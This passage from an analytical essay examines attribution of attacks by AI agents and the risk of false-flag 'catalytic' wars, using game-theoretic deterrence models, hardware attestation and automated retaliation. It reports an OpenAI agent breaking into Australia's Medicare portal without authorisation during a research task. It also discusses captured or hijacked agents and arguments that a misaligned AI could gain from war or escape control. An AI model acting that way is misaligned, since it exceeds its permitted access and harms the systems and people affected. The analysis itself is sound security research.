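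Some of these choices reflect the framework's different purpose, since Ramil and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that trade and make payments. One threat they list is an owner who refuses responsibility for what an agent did, and the delegation layer is supposed to make that impossible. This is sensible in commerce, where somebody has to pay for the loss and the owner chose to use the agent. But a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know who intended the attack, and a system designed to hold owners liable regardless of intention would attribute an attack by a hijacked agent to the agent's owner with high confidence.

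Hardware attestation can establish what software a machine is running. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts in a protected part of the chip, the chip signs a hash of it together with a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one. With a suitable design, this can show that a specific model with specific standing instructions was loaded on a genuine chip. The attestation does not cover what the agent read afterwards, unless the protected program also signs a record of every input.

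Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out so that their framework can run on any machine. Relying on trusted hardware is also difficult in a dispute between states, because the suspect owns it. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that let them forge attestations. A hacker on another continent would lack the physical access, but a government could carry out the attack in its own data centre. The victim would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be aligned with the other side.

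Standards bodies are working on many of the components. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised decentralised identifiers in 2022, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023. The Task Force's 2020 standard for exchanging access tokens already allows a token to name both the person who gave permission and the program acting for that person. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE, a standard for certificates in cloud systems, identifies the machine or container but not the model weights inside it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a paper about agents' identity and permissions.

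Most of this work is meant to help agents prove their identity to systems they are entitled to use. An attacker can choose not to sign, so the victim can't learn from an unsigned attack whose agent it was. A signed attack would raise doubts, since a government that wanted to hide its role would be unlikely to sign. It would suggest that the agent had been captured or had acted without orders, or that the attacker wanted the victim to think so.

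### The Medicare breach

In 2026, an AI agent hacked an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Tracing the attack took months, even though the agent's owner kept logs, had no motive to attack and admitted what had happened.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using documents released to the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way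 to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI did not know about this at the time. After the Hugging Face break-in, it began reviewing billions of past training and testing runs for similar cases. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. Smalley and Greig report that the company then waited another four weeks because it wanted to give the Australian government a full account. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the breach and the company's response.

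The notification also went badly. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

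Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion on its own. The agency could confirm that the vulnerability existed, but it learned from OpenAI which model had been running, whose it was and what task it had been working on. The government accepted that nobody had ordered the attack, and it had good reasons to. OpenAI had confessed before anyone accused it, the confession was embarrassing, the harm was small, and the company had admitted a similar incident in July. A rival power accused of causing a blackout would have few of these advantages.

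Because of this delay, an innocent owner may honestly deny an attack that its agent did carry out. If Australia had asked OpenAI in early July whether one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal, the company would probably have replied that it knew of no such break-in. A government with thousands of agents may likewise not know what they have done, and having to correct an early denial will damage its credibility when it most needs to be believed. Australia could have made the search much quicker by supplying the time of the attack and some of the data the agent had read, as in the method that Chocron and colleagues propose, but only if it had noticed the attack and known whom to ask.

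### The denial problem

An owner whose agent really was stolen can say only that, and a guilty owner can always make the same claim, so the innocent owner's denial is very weak evidence.

Suppose the victim thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent's owner ordered the attack, or odds of 4 to 1. An innocent owner would certainly deny it. If a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial reduces the odds to 3.8 to 1, or a 79% chance.

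Evidence that is harder for a guilty owner to produce would count for more. Suppose the owner hands over a log containing a planted instruction. An innocent owner might be able to do this only 80% of the time, because the instigator sometimes deletes the evidence, while a guilty owner might manage a convincing fake 20% of the time. The odds that the owner is guilty then fall from 4 to 1 to even. The percentages are invented, but they suggest why an owner would benefit from making its logs hard to fake. It could send a hash of them to an outside party every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it would prevent the owner from secretly rewriting the log after an accusation. It would not expose an owner that planned ahead and staged its own hijacking.

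An innocent owner may also refuse to show its logs. In the invented case, the captured agents were searching their own government's networks for security holes, so their logs effectively list those holes. No government would want to give such logs to a rival preparing to strike it. The logs might also expose other secret operations the agents had worked on. But to the victim, the owner would look like a suspect withholding the proof of innocence it claims to have.

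States have falsely claimed before that others were impersonating their forces. In March 2014, when soldiers without insignia had taken control of Crimea, President Vladimir Putin said that they were local self-defence forces and that anyone could buy a similar uniform in a shop. In April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there in support. Anyone who remembered this would have had good reason to be sceptical of the next claim of impersonation.

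AI agents give a guilty owner more excuses. It can claim that an intruder took over the agent, that someone impersonated it, or that it acted without orders. Each real incident of this kind makes the same excuse more believable from guilty and innocent owners alike, so hearing it doesn't help the victim tell whether the owner is guilty. If the victim accepted the excuse, other governments would learn that they could attack through their own agents and report them stolen. The victim may therefore hold the owner responsible even when it thinks the denial could be true. The owner is most likely to be believed if it reported the theft before the attack, which it can do only if it noticed the theft.

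## When a victim would retaliate against the wrong party

A victim that is 79% sure of the owner's guilt, as in the example of the denial, still has to decide whether that is sure enough to strike. That depends on what it would gain by hitting the guilty party and lose by hitting an innocent one. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this choice as a mathematical game. The paper was written with human hackers in mind, but the game works the same way if an AI agent carries out the attack.

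### How sure is sure enough

The game has one victim and several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The victim then sees a signal, which represents everything it knows about where a possible attack came from, such as server locations and coding style. One possible signal, called the null signal, means that the victim sees nothing unusual. After any other signal, the victim may retaliate against one or more of the potential attackers.

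The signal can mislead the victim in three ways. In a false alarm, the victim sees an attack that never happened. Before the 2018 American elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian break-in. In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz, Iran suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home.

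The third error is misidentification, in which the victim blames the wrong party. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. It suspected Iraq, and according to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A catalytic plot needs this kind of error, and the teenagers drew suspicion onto Iraq apparently without meaning to frame anybody.

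The victim's payoffs decide what it does with the signal. Retaliating brings it a benefit *y*, which might come from disrupting the attack, discouraging the next one or satisfying a wish for revenge. If the target is innocent, the victim also pays a cost of 1, the unit for measuring *y*. Let β be the victim's belief, between 0 and 1, that a suspect is guilty. Retaliating against that suspect is then worth, on average,

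β*y* + (1 − β)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − β)

so the victim retaliates when *y* is greater than 1 − β. If *y* is 0.3, it has to be more than 70% sure. If a mistake would cost a hundred times as much as retaliation is worth, *y* is 0.01 and the victim has to be more than 99% sure.

The attackers don't know the victim's *y* exactly, so they can only estimate how likely the victim is to retaliate after each signal. The game also assumes that a victim certain of the culprit would retaliate. That is reasonable for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack, but nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether a government would carry out a threat of nuclear retaliation when the other side can strike back.

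### Why one aggressor makes others bolder

An attacker in this game attacks when its gain is larger than the resulting rise in its own chance of facing retaliation, so it attacks more readily when it is less suspect. If one party starts attacking more often, the victim becomes readier to blame that party for any attack and less ready to blame the others, who can then attack at less risk. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Sandeep Baliga gives the example that once the Americans expect Russian attacks, then China or even France can hack them and count on Russia to get the blame.

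The effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every party doubled its rate of attack, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game always settles at a single set of attack rates.

More surprisingly, better attribution can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, North Korea is the only potential attacker, and the Americans' evidence is an apparent attack from North Korean servers. This evidence appears after three quarters of real attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. North Korea gains a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation, and the American *y* is 0.5. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. The Americans are therefore 50% sure that it attacked when they see the evidence, and they then retaliate two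 thirds of the time.

Then American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks, and the United States retaliates whenever they do. That 25% chance of retaliation is not enough by itself to deter North Korea, because its gain from attacking is worth a 33% risk. An apparent attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, since the analysts might well have found the snippet if North Korea had really attacked. The United States therefore retaliates after only a third of these apparent attacks, and North Korea raises its rate of attack from 25% to 33%. The United States ends up worse off if attacks do it enough harm.

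Digital signatures on AI agents could have a similar effect. If investigators expected a government's agents to sign their actions, they would be less inclined to blame that government for an unsigned attack. The government could exploit this by leaving the signature off.

In another of the paper's examples, a country gets better at noticing attacks but worse at telling them apart. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It then learns to detect the missing third, but mistakes them for Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops acting on them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of these Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran loses confidence in signs of an Israeli attack too. Eventually Israel and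 Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the victim can also tell who launched them. But a victim is better off missing an attack than detecting it and failing to suspect the real attacker enough to act. Nobody could miss a blackout, but a finding of "origin unknown" would have much the same effect as missing the attack, as long as the victim did not retaliate against anyone because of it.

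### An instigator that wants the retaliation to happen

Baliga and colleagues extend the game to false flags by letting one attacker imitate any of the others. Their Proposition 6 says that, other things being equal, the imitator will more often choose a party that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. The victim already suspects an aggressive party. If a party is easy to detect and identify, its own attacks nearly always point to it, so evidence pointing to it is usually genuine and the victim has less reason to look for another attacker.

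This imitator wants to avoid punishment. In the game, no attacker cares what happens to another, so the imitator is equally content if the victim hits the wrong party or does nothing. The GRU lost nothing when some of the clues in Olympic Destroyer pointed to China instead of North Korea. But the instigator of a catalytic war needs the victim to be sure enough of the owner's guilt to strike, which is much harder for a forgery to achieve than confusion.

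The paper's proofs assume that attackers are indifferent to one another, so they don't cover a catalytic instigator. Some of the reasoning holds without that assumption. The victim's rule stays the same whatever the instigator wants, because the victim cares only about who is guilty. Proposition 6 also still ranks targets sensibly, since the features that draw suspicion away from an imitator mostly also draw it towards the owner. But a catalytic instigator also needs an owner that can and will hit back. North Korea's or Iran's reputation may be excellent cover for espionage, but an instigator that wanted a war between the United States and China would have to imitate one of those two countries.

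Part of the argument about boldness still holds. A more aggressive owner makes staging an attack more attractive, because the victim will more readily believe the evidence against that owner. More staging makes a guilty owner bolder, because someone else could plausibly be to blame. But instigators hinder one another, since each staged attack that is exposed makes the next one less convincing, whereas ordinary attackers benefit when others attack more.

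American caution towards China may be an example. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American networks and took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter, in a series of break-ins later called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country trying to implicate China. When investigators uncovered GhostNet, a large spying operation run from China, in 2009, they also considered whether another state had worked from inside China to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts help explain why the United States did not retaliate. Governments seldom retaliate forcefully for espionage anyway, so it is hard to know how much the doubts mattered.

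Two of the paper's other results reverse when the instigator expects the owner to be punished instead. In the original game, a victim suffers fewer attacks if it is readier to retaliate or adds a more destructive weapon to its options, because the attacker might be punished. Those same changes make the victim a more attractive target for an instigator that expects the retaliation to fall on the owner. Kellogg Insight draws a similar lesson from the research, that somebody trying to start a conflict between the United States and Russia could exploit a policy of overwhelming retaliation at a time of high distrust. A government therefore can't deter both kinds of attacker just by becoming more threatening, and also has to make retaliation depend on good evidence.

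### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are invented. They also hold each party's rate of attack fixed, although in a full game the rates would respond to each other. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a 2% chance that the owner orders an attack, and that evidence pointing to its agent then appears 90% of the time. There is a 0.5% chance that an instigator stages an attack instead, and it manages to produce the same evidence 60% of the time. If nothing else can produce the evidence, a victim that sees it should believe in the owner's guilt with probability

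(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 0.6) = 0.018 / 0.021 ≈ 86%

If the chance of staging rises to 4%, the belief falls to 43% on the same evidence. If staging instead stays at 0.5% and the victim adopts an authentication system that only 5% of staged attacks can get past, the belief rises to 99%, because successful forgeries become so rare.

Suppose the victim's *y* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The victim retaliates when *y* exceeds 1 − β, which has probability β, so a victim that is 86% sure retaliates 86% of the time. The overall chance of mistaken retaliation is this probability times the chance that a staged attack produces the evidence. In the first case, it is 0.003 × 0.857, or about 0.26%.

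| Case | Belief that the owner is guilty | Chance that a given staged attack brings retaliation on the owner | Overall chance of mistaken retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging is rare (0.5%) | 86% | 51% | 0.26% |
| Staging is common (4%) | 43% | 26% | 1.0% |
| Staging is rare, with authentication | 99% | 5% | 0.025% |

Authentication makes the victim more willing to act on the evidence, but it makes mistaken retaliation about a tenth as likely, because far fewer forgeries succeed. The number of successful forgeries falls to a twelfth, while the victim's confidence in the evidence, already 86%, can rise by only about a sixth.

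When staging is common, each attempt is only half as likely to work, but there are eight times as many attempts, so the victim retaliates against the wrong party more often. It would also fail to retaliate against guilty owners after 57% of the real attacks that left evidence, compared with 14% when staging was rare. An owner that noticed this might order more attacks.

The benefit of authentication depends partly on the assumption about *y*. A cautious victim whose *y* is always 0.1 retaliates only if it is more than 90% sure. Without authentication, it is 86% sure and never retaliates. Authentication makes it 99% sure, so it always retaliates, and the chance of a mistake rises from zero to 0.025%, which is still small. A government deciding whether to use nuclear weapons ought to resemble this victim more than the one in the table.

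The example also assumes that authentication stops the instigator's method. It could well stop an impersonator, but a captured agent still has its own keys and would pass. Suppose the instigator captures agents and still produces the evidence 60% of the time, while the victim trusts its new system and thinks the figure is 5%. The victim will be 99% sure when it should be 86% sure. With *y* spread evenly, the chance of mistaken retaliation rises slightly, from 0.26% to 0.30%, so a system that victims trust too much can be worse than none.

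The possibility of an accident would make the victim less confident in every case that the owner meant to attack. If there is also a 1% chance that the owner's agent attacks without orders, and such an attack leaves the same evidence 90% of the time, the victim's confidence in the first case falls from 86% to 60%. The run of such incidents in 2026 is therefore a reason for victims to be slower to assume that the owner meant to attack.

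### The Blame Game

A victim that is certain who attacked it may still do nothing. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not at first acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, explain such cases with a model they call the Blame Game. Syria knew who had attacked it but could not hurt Israel, and accusing Israel without retaliating would only have made Syria look weak.

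The game has an attacker, A, and a victim, B. A is either vulnerable to blame or not, meaning that B's accusation and whatever punishment goes with it will either hurt A or leave it unharmed. B may or may not know which. A victim that does not know has to go by its belief, *v*, that A is vulnerable. Blaming A makes sense for it when

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

Here *C* is what B loses if it blames an A that turns out not to be vulnerable, for example by looking powerless or provoking a counterattack. B gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable A, and *n* is the cost of doing nothing, such as public anger at a weak government. The formula comes from comparing the two choices. Blaming A is worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* on average, doing nothing is worth −*n*, and the threshold is the value of *v* at which they are equal. (The paper's conclusion prints a different formula, which does not follow from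 the game's payoffs.)

With invented values of *C* = 6, *g* = 2 and *n* = 1, B will blame A only if it is more than 62.5% sure that A is vulnerable. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold drops to 25%. If *n* is greater than *C*, B will blame A no matter how unlikely that is to do any good. An instigator can therefore make B more likely to blame A by choosing an attack that the public can't ignore. Blacking out a capital in January would raise *n* much more than copying documents would.

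The threshold concerns only whether A can be hurt, not whether A is guilty. Edwards and colleagues assume that B believes A attacked, and they leave out cases in which B knowingly accuses an innocent party. Their model therefore begins where that of Baliga and colleagues ends. Before retaliating, a victim has to be sure enough both that the owner attacked and that striking the owner will achieve something.

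Edwards and colleagues use the game to work out when a third party or an accident could break a peace between A and B. For that to happen, B, believing that A attacked it, must find it worthwhile to blame A. Then A, which now sees itself as the victim, must find it worthwhile to attack B. If either condition fails, the conflict goes no further.

The conditions that keep the peace in this game can also make it easy to break. Each side refrains from attacking only if it is vulnerable to the other. In one kind of peace, each side is confident that it could hurt the other, and each knows that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. If a third party fools B into blaming A for an attack, B's confidence leads it to punish A, and A has the same reason to hit back. In another kind of peace, A holds back because B might turn out to know that A is vulnerable, but B does not know this and is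 not confident of it. A staged attack would fail there because B would not risk blaming A. Edwards and colleagues do not draw this contrast, but it follows from their results. It suggests that false flags are most dangerous between rivals that are confident they can punish each other.

A, the wrongly blamed party, would usually have an easier decision than B, the victim. If B retaliates with missiles, A can trace them to B, and A knows that it did not order the original attack. Baliga and colleagues suggest that confusion might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, because a party hit by mistake may be unable to tell who attacked it and so may not hit back. This could contain an exchange of anonymous cyberattacks, but it would not help once the victim retaliated openly.

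In 2008, after another group, Islamic Jihad, fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas that it would hold it responsible for any attack from the territory. Edwards and colleagues note that Hamas then usually had good reason to restrain the group. Governments could treat the owners of AI agents the same way, which would encourage owners to guard their agents well. But Hamas could see what Islamic Jihad was doing and had some power over it, whereas an owner may not know that somebody has taken one of its agents. Automatic responsibility would also mean that the instigator didn't have to persuade the victim that the owner had ordered the attack.

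### Who would want such a war

A rival state has the most obvious motive, which is to weaken two competitors by drawing them into a war with each other, a strategy known as "bait and bleed". Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it". He did not name a government that has this motive.

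A non-state group may have less to lose than a state if it is identified. In the game of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker's aggressiveness depends on its gain relative to the harm it would suffer from retaliation, so a group with few assets counts as very aggressive even if its gains are modest. Such a group may also want only to cause a crisis. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström describe the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency. At the time, Pakistan was trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border. When India mobilised for war, Pakistan moved those troops to face it. Baliga and Sjöström argue that militants inflame the conflict partly because it relieves the pressure on them.

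Their model explains why leaders respond to a provocation that neither of them wanted. Two leaders each choose between a hawkish and a dovish policy, and neither knows how much the other dislikes conflict. Many leaders are moderates, who prefer peace but turn hawkish if they expect hostility. An extremist in one country knows its own leader's leanings and stages a public provocation when that leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful. The other country's leader then expects trouble and takes a hard line, the moderate expects this and does the same, and both end up worse off than they would have been without the extremist.

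The leaders could in principle agree to ignore the provocation, but each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement. A leader who stays calm may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the Iran hostage crisis.

Unlike a catalytic instigator, this extremist has an identity and aims that everyone knows, and it wants its own country to be aggressive but prefers that the other side stay peaceful. The result is still relevant because the provocation works without deceiving anyone about its source. Even if an investigation showed that a third party had staged an attack, each government might still fear that the other was about to strike, and exposure might come too late to calm them.

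In the model, an extremist that does not know its own leader's leanings is more likely to benefit from a provocation when tension is high. When tension is low, the other country may turn hawkish while the extremist's leader stays peaceful, which is the extremist's worst outcome. An outsider staging an attack would have even less inside knowledge, which gives it one more reason to wait for a crisis.

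A company could also be an instigator. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which a robotics firm destroys foreign spy drones and launches an unauthorised counterattack abroad. Its own government sends the police to bring the firm under control. Because they fear for their lives and freedom, the executives secretly carry out a cyberattack on that government, partly to distract it and partly to make it more willing to attack the foreign country. Investigators trace the attack to the firm, and the government uses military force against it.

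The case for an AI system as the instigator is much weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a common argument that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival make almost any goal easier to reach. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars between smaller powers could help a misaligned system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend. Armed forces might give it sensitive data, let it issue commands and supervise it less, while a long war wore down the officials responsible for correcting it. The paper describes this as most plausible in fragile states and adds that more access does not always make a system more likely to escape control.

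Together, these arguments imply that some AI systems could benefit from a war. Neither work claims that a system would start one by framing someone else. A system that wanted to survive would have reason not to, because it would depend on power stations, data centres and chip factories, which are obvious targets in a war between major powers.

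## Why time pressure and automated retaliation matter

The retaliation rule of Baliga and colleagues specifies how sure a victim must be before it strikes, but not how long it can spend gathering evidence. A government that expects a missile attack that night cannot wait weeks. Kaspersky took 27 days to publish its proof of the forgery in Olympic Destroyer, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover its own agent's break-in at Medicare.

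### Where the hurry comes from

In his 1960 essay, Schelling traces the pressure to decide quickly to the advantage of striking first, and he wanted governments to work on the decision to fight as well as on preventing accidents. A country can spend an hour finding out whether a war has begun if it loses nothing by striking an hour after its enemy, but not if it might lose most of its missiles in that time. The enemy faces the same choice, so each side also has to fear that the other will strike first because it expects to be attacked.

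A simple formula, which is not in the essay, captures the reasoning. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. Striking first brings a war that costs it *A*. Waiting costs nothing if the rival does nothing, but if the rival attacks, the war costs a larger amount, *B*. Striking first is the cheaper choice on average when

*p* > *A* / *B*

With *A* = 60 and *B* = 100, the government would strike once it was more than 60% sure that an attack was coming. If it moved its missiles into submarines, a surprise attack would do its forces less harm, and *B* might fall to 62. It would then have to be about 97% sure before striking.

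Threatening the rival more heavily does not solve the problem. Schelling points out that many steps that make an enemy more afraid to attack also make it more afraid to wait. Weapons that could destroy its missiles on the ground, for example, can do both. A frightened government may then see striking first as the cautious choice.

He compares two ways of making sure that a country can retaliate. Radar and satellites can give the country enough warning to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive, but whenever the alarm sounds, its leaders must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing their force. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos can survive an attack even without warning, so they give both sides time to check whether an alarm is real.

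For the same reason, a force that has more accidents may still make war less likely. Schelling's example is keeping some bombers in the air at all times. Even if this caused more accidents than keeping them on the ground, those bombers would survive a surprise attack, so nobody would have to rush. American bombers on such flights crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and neither crash led to war.

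Historians have questioned how much this theory explains. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling also advised governments to frighten their rivals. During the Berlin crisis of July 1961, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed planning for nuclear strikes to show resolve and raise the risk of a wider war. The essay also argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplistic reading of history when they blamed wars on surprise attacks and arms races. A government that deliberately raises the risk of war in a crisis makes it easier for an instigator to start one with a staged attack, and even a government whose forces are safe from attack may strike the wrong party out of anger.

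### When somebody can capture the force

Schelling wrote about bombers and missiles, so applying his argument to AI agents is an untested inference. Suppose a government keeps several thousand copies of an agent ready to retaliate by disabling a rival's networks.

If the rival can only destroy these copies, for example by bombing data centres, dispersal gives the government time, much as submarines do. The government can spread the copies over many sites and store the weights offline. Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. With 20 sites, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and with 50 sites it is 99.5%. A surviving site can start new copies if it still has hardware, power and a way into the rival's networks. The rival may well try such a strike. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook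 and Pruet, 2025) warns that a lead of several months in AI could provoke attacks on the leader's AI infrastructure.

If the rival or an instigator can also capture the copies, the government may lose control of its force by waiting. An owner with 1,000 copies has 600 left whether 400 are bombed or captured, but after a capture it also faces the other 400. It may not know which copies it still controls, because a hijacked copy can keep sending normal reports. Dispersal may also give a hijacker more ways in. All of this makes being attacked first more damaging, which raises *B* in the formula. If *B* went from 62 to 150, the government would strike once it was 40% sure of an attack, instead of 97%.

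By capturing a handful of agents and using them to attack the owner's rival, an instigator could make both governments doubt whether the owner still controls thousands of others. The owner would learn that some of its agents had attacked without orders, and would have to work out how many more it had lost while the rival was deciding whether to retaliate. It may want to use the remaining agents before it loses them too. If the rival expects that, it has a reason to strike sooner.

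The owner may be able to regain time to wait by revoking the credentials of any copy it doubts and requiring an official to enter a fresh code before any copy attacks. A hijacker then couldn't use the copies it captured, so their capture would be little worse for the owner than losing them to bombs. But revoking every copy's credentials would disarm the owner during a crisis, and an instigator that could forge the revocation order could do the same. Human approval also works better for a single large attack than for agents that make thousands of small decisions inside a rival's networks.

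A government that also has nuclear missiles in submarines could lose all its agents and still retaliate, so it would have little need to hurry. Capture therefore creates strong pressure to act quickly only if agents are a country's main means of retaliation, or if they help run the warning and communication systems its nuclear forces rely on. States that fear for their nuclear forces may plan to launch while an attack is under way, or as soon as they detect one. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls such postures destabilising.

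In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report a war game in which 580 players acted as the leaders of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and some received a way to attack the rival's. Fear about their own system gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged them to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it. The game didn't involve AI copies, but it suggests that a government afraid of losing control might turn to automation before it turned to a first strike.

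### What automation changes

Automated retaliation removes the pause in which people can discover a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department centre, warns that military AI is shortening the time between detection and decision, which leaves less opportunity for this kind of human judgment.

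Petrov's suspicion of his equipment would not have been enough against an attack by a captured agent, because the power in the victim's capital really would be out and the evidence really would lead to the agent's owner. Investigators would need time to discover that someone else had captured the agent, and a system that retaliated within seconds or minutes would act before they had started.

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, gave the best-known account of such a system. In 2014 he told *Wired* that an NSA programme called MonsterMind could detect a cyberattack and strike back with no human involved. He worried that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and that the United States would then hit a Russian hospital. The NSA has not confirmed that the programme exists.

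Automation also helps an instigator plan, because a fixed rule responds to the same evidence in the same way. A cabinet may react differently from one week to the next, and the instigator gets few chances to observe it. With an automated system, the instigator could make small intrusions from various borrowed addresses and see which ones provoked a response. If the system used a public model to judge the evidence, the instigator could rent that model and test forgeries in private until one succeeded. The instigator would no longer have to convince a person who might ask why the agent's owner would do something so foolish.

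Keeping a rule for automatic retaliation secret would make it harder to exploit, but the threat deters only those who know about it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, discusses Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that would launch automatically if an enemy did certain things. An enemy that knew what would trigger the box would gain nothing by testing the other side's resolve, but an instigator that knew the trigger would know what to fake. Johnson lists false-flag operations and spoofing among the ways such a system could go wrong.

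There are serious arguments for automation. It makes a threat credible even if an enemy doubts that a leader would carry it out, or hopes to kill the leader first. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggest that automated threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control.

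An automatic system can give leaders more time to decide. The Soviet Union built one called Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand. According to most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, said it was meant to let leaders wait when an alarm might be false, because the country could retaliate even if they died.

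Perimetr required nuclear explosions and the loss of the high command, so a blackout in the capital would not have triggered it. A system that automatically retaliated against cyberattacks would react to much less, and it would also have to select a target. Perimetr did not identify the attacker. That was fairly safe when only one enemy could plausibly have destroyed Moscow, but it would be risky after a cyberattack.

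### Do victims hold back?

In 1998, three teenagers used a known flaw in the Solaris operating system to break into unclassified military computers. Investigators named the intrusions Solar Sunrise. The Pentagon initially suspected Iraq, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

About three weeks after the first alarm, FBI agents searched the homes of the two Californians, and Israeli police arrested their mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum, in March. The United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusions, but this is only modest evidence of restraint, because the hackers had done little damage and investigators had three weeks in which nothing worse happened. An instigator that wanted a war would try to cause more damage and leave investigators less time.

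In experiments, people have mostly been cautious about answering cyberattacks with force. Schneider reviewed war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players were reluctant to retaliate militarily for cyberattacks, even those with serious effects. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did similar damage.

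That caution may not last if people die. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed fabricated television reports of attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, mainly because of anger rather than fear. A blackout in January could well kill people. But surveys measure what the public says about an imaginary attack, and a cabinet has to consider what the other side would do next.

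### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

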